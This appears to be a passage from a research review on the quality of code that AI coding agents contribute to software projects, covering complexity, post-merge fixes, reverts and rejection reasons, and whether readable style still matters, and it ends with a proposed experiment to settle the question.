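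Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, used the same method on 518 projects that adopted autonomous coding agents. Complexity rose by 35% in projects new to AI tools and by 43% in projects that already used AI editors. In the second group, complexity was already higher two months before the first agent's pull request, so agents can't explain the whole increase.

Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed these projects in *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026). Among projects new to AI tools, complexity rose by 53% in those without shared instruction files for the tools and by 27% in those with such files. The files may help agents follow local conventions, or careful teams may both write such files and keep their code simple. The researchers treat the result as a hypothesis to test.

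More complex functions don't necessarily mean a worse overall design. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, compared 74 Java projects that adopted agents with 77 that didn't. The adopters' code grew by an extra 12.8%, but the number of design problems, such as circular dependencies, barely changed. Six months may be too short for such problems to build up.

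Faults found after a merge are a more direct sign of trouble. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that corrected a specific earlier one. Within 30 days, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (range 1.10 to 2.39). Signals visible to reviewers at merge hardly differed between the agents' pull requests that later needed fixes and those that didn't. One exception was the number of commits. Pull requests with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix.

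Kraishan measured reverts, where a project undoes a change, with more mixed results. Over 90 days, the revert rate was 6.1% for Codex, 11.5% for humans and 14.5% for Devin, and no agent's code needed clearly more follow-up work per line than human code. Yet Codex had the highest rate of follow-up fixes in the other study. Teams may tend to fix Codex's mistakes but revert Devin's. Kraishan's count may also include reverts of unrelated work, because it covers any revert that touched the most-changed file.

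Both studies used pull requests from late 2024 to mid-2025. Neither sorted the faults by cause, so they can't show how many fixes or reverts happened because an agent had left out error handling.

Rejected pull requests are limited evidence of poor quality because the reasons for rejection often have little to do with the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests by agents and found a visible failure by the agent in 35.7% of them. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), reviewers abandoned 38% of 600 rejected pull requests, the most common pattern, while problems in the code accounted for 22%. Some reasons concern the service behind the agent, such as the usage limit that stopped Copilot in a case from *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026). Others concern reviewers' time. In the sample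 for *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), only agents had pull requests rejected for being too large.

A low acceptance rate is poor evidence of low quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes a project in which the same performance-improving deletion was merged under a human's name but stalled under a bot's. Among 358 closed performance fixes, projects merged 40% of the agents' and 79% of the humans'. Once a reviewer had approved a fix, the rates were 95% for agents and 94% for humans.

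### Whether readable code still matters

Many style conventions exist because people have limited time and memory. Short functions, helpful comments and consistent names make code easier for people to read, but they may make little difference to a model. If agents do most of the maintenance, a rubric that rewards these conventions might be measuring how readable the code is to people who rarely read it.

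Some evidence suggests that low quality scores may not predict later trouble. Tidier code didn't help agents solve more of SlopCodeBench, and SWE-Maintain found no clear penalty for agents' code that passed its tests. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review. In their own data, the agent that wrote the faulty change also opened 69.6% of the fixes.

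The opposing view is that bad structure slows agents too. Dex Horthy, who runs the developer-tools company HumanLayer, argues that agents imitate the code they find, so each bad pattern makes the next one more likely. His team let lightly supervised agents build a system for three or four months and deliberately left questionable code in place. They abandoned the resulting 30,000 to 40,000 lines, which included a very complicated arrangement of four communicating processes. This is one anecdote from someone who sells tools for keeping engineers in charge of agents' work, but python-unidiff shows the same kind of imitation under controlled conditions, although the agent copied a bug there, not merely ugly code.

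People also still have to fix and answer for agents' code. Humans opened 27.4% of the fixes, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study that found agents' terms of service make the user legally responsible for generated code. Someone responsible for a payment system needs to be able to understand it, even if an agent could maintain it alone. METR's reviews and FrontierCode's style criteria measure what maintainers will accept, which is useful as long as maintainers decide whether to accept code.

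The two sides are partly arguing about different criteria. A comment on how to run the contact script mostly helps people. Keeping the copying loop in one place helps both people and agents, since either can fix one copy and miss the other two. The `log_event` convention affects what the program does, because it determines where its messages end up. It would be reasonable to drop criteria like the comment for code that no person will read, but there is much less reason to drop the others.

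An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would take patches that pass the same functional and robustness checks, then write a well-organised version of each and one with duplicated code and overgrown functions. Agents would make a long series of changes to both versions, ideally in large codebases. If they succeeded equally often at the same cost, structure would matter little to them. A third version with poor names and no comments would separately test the conventions meant for human readers.

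The experiment would have to be fairly large. With 619 pairs, Pan and colleagues could measure the gap for test-passing code to within about 3.3 points, and measuring it to within 1.5 points would take about 3,000 pairs. The experiment would also need human developers, whom both CodeThread and SWE-Maintain left out. They could review and change the same versions while researchers recorded how long they took and how many planted faults they missed. If poor structure slowed people but not agents, the value of style criteria would depend on how often a person still has to intervene.
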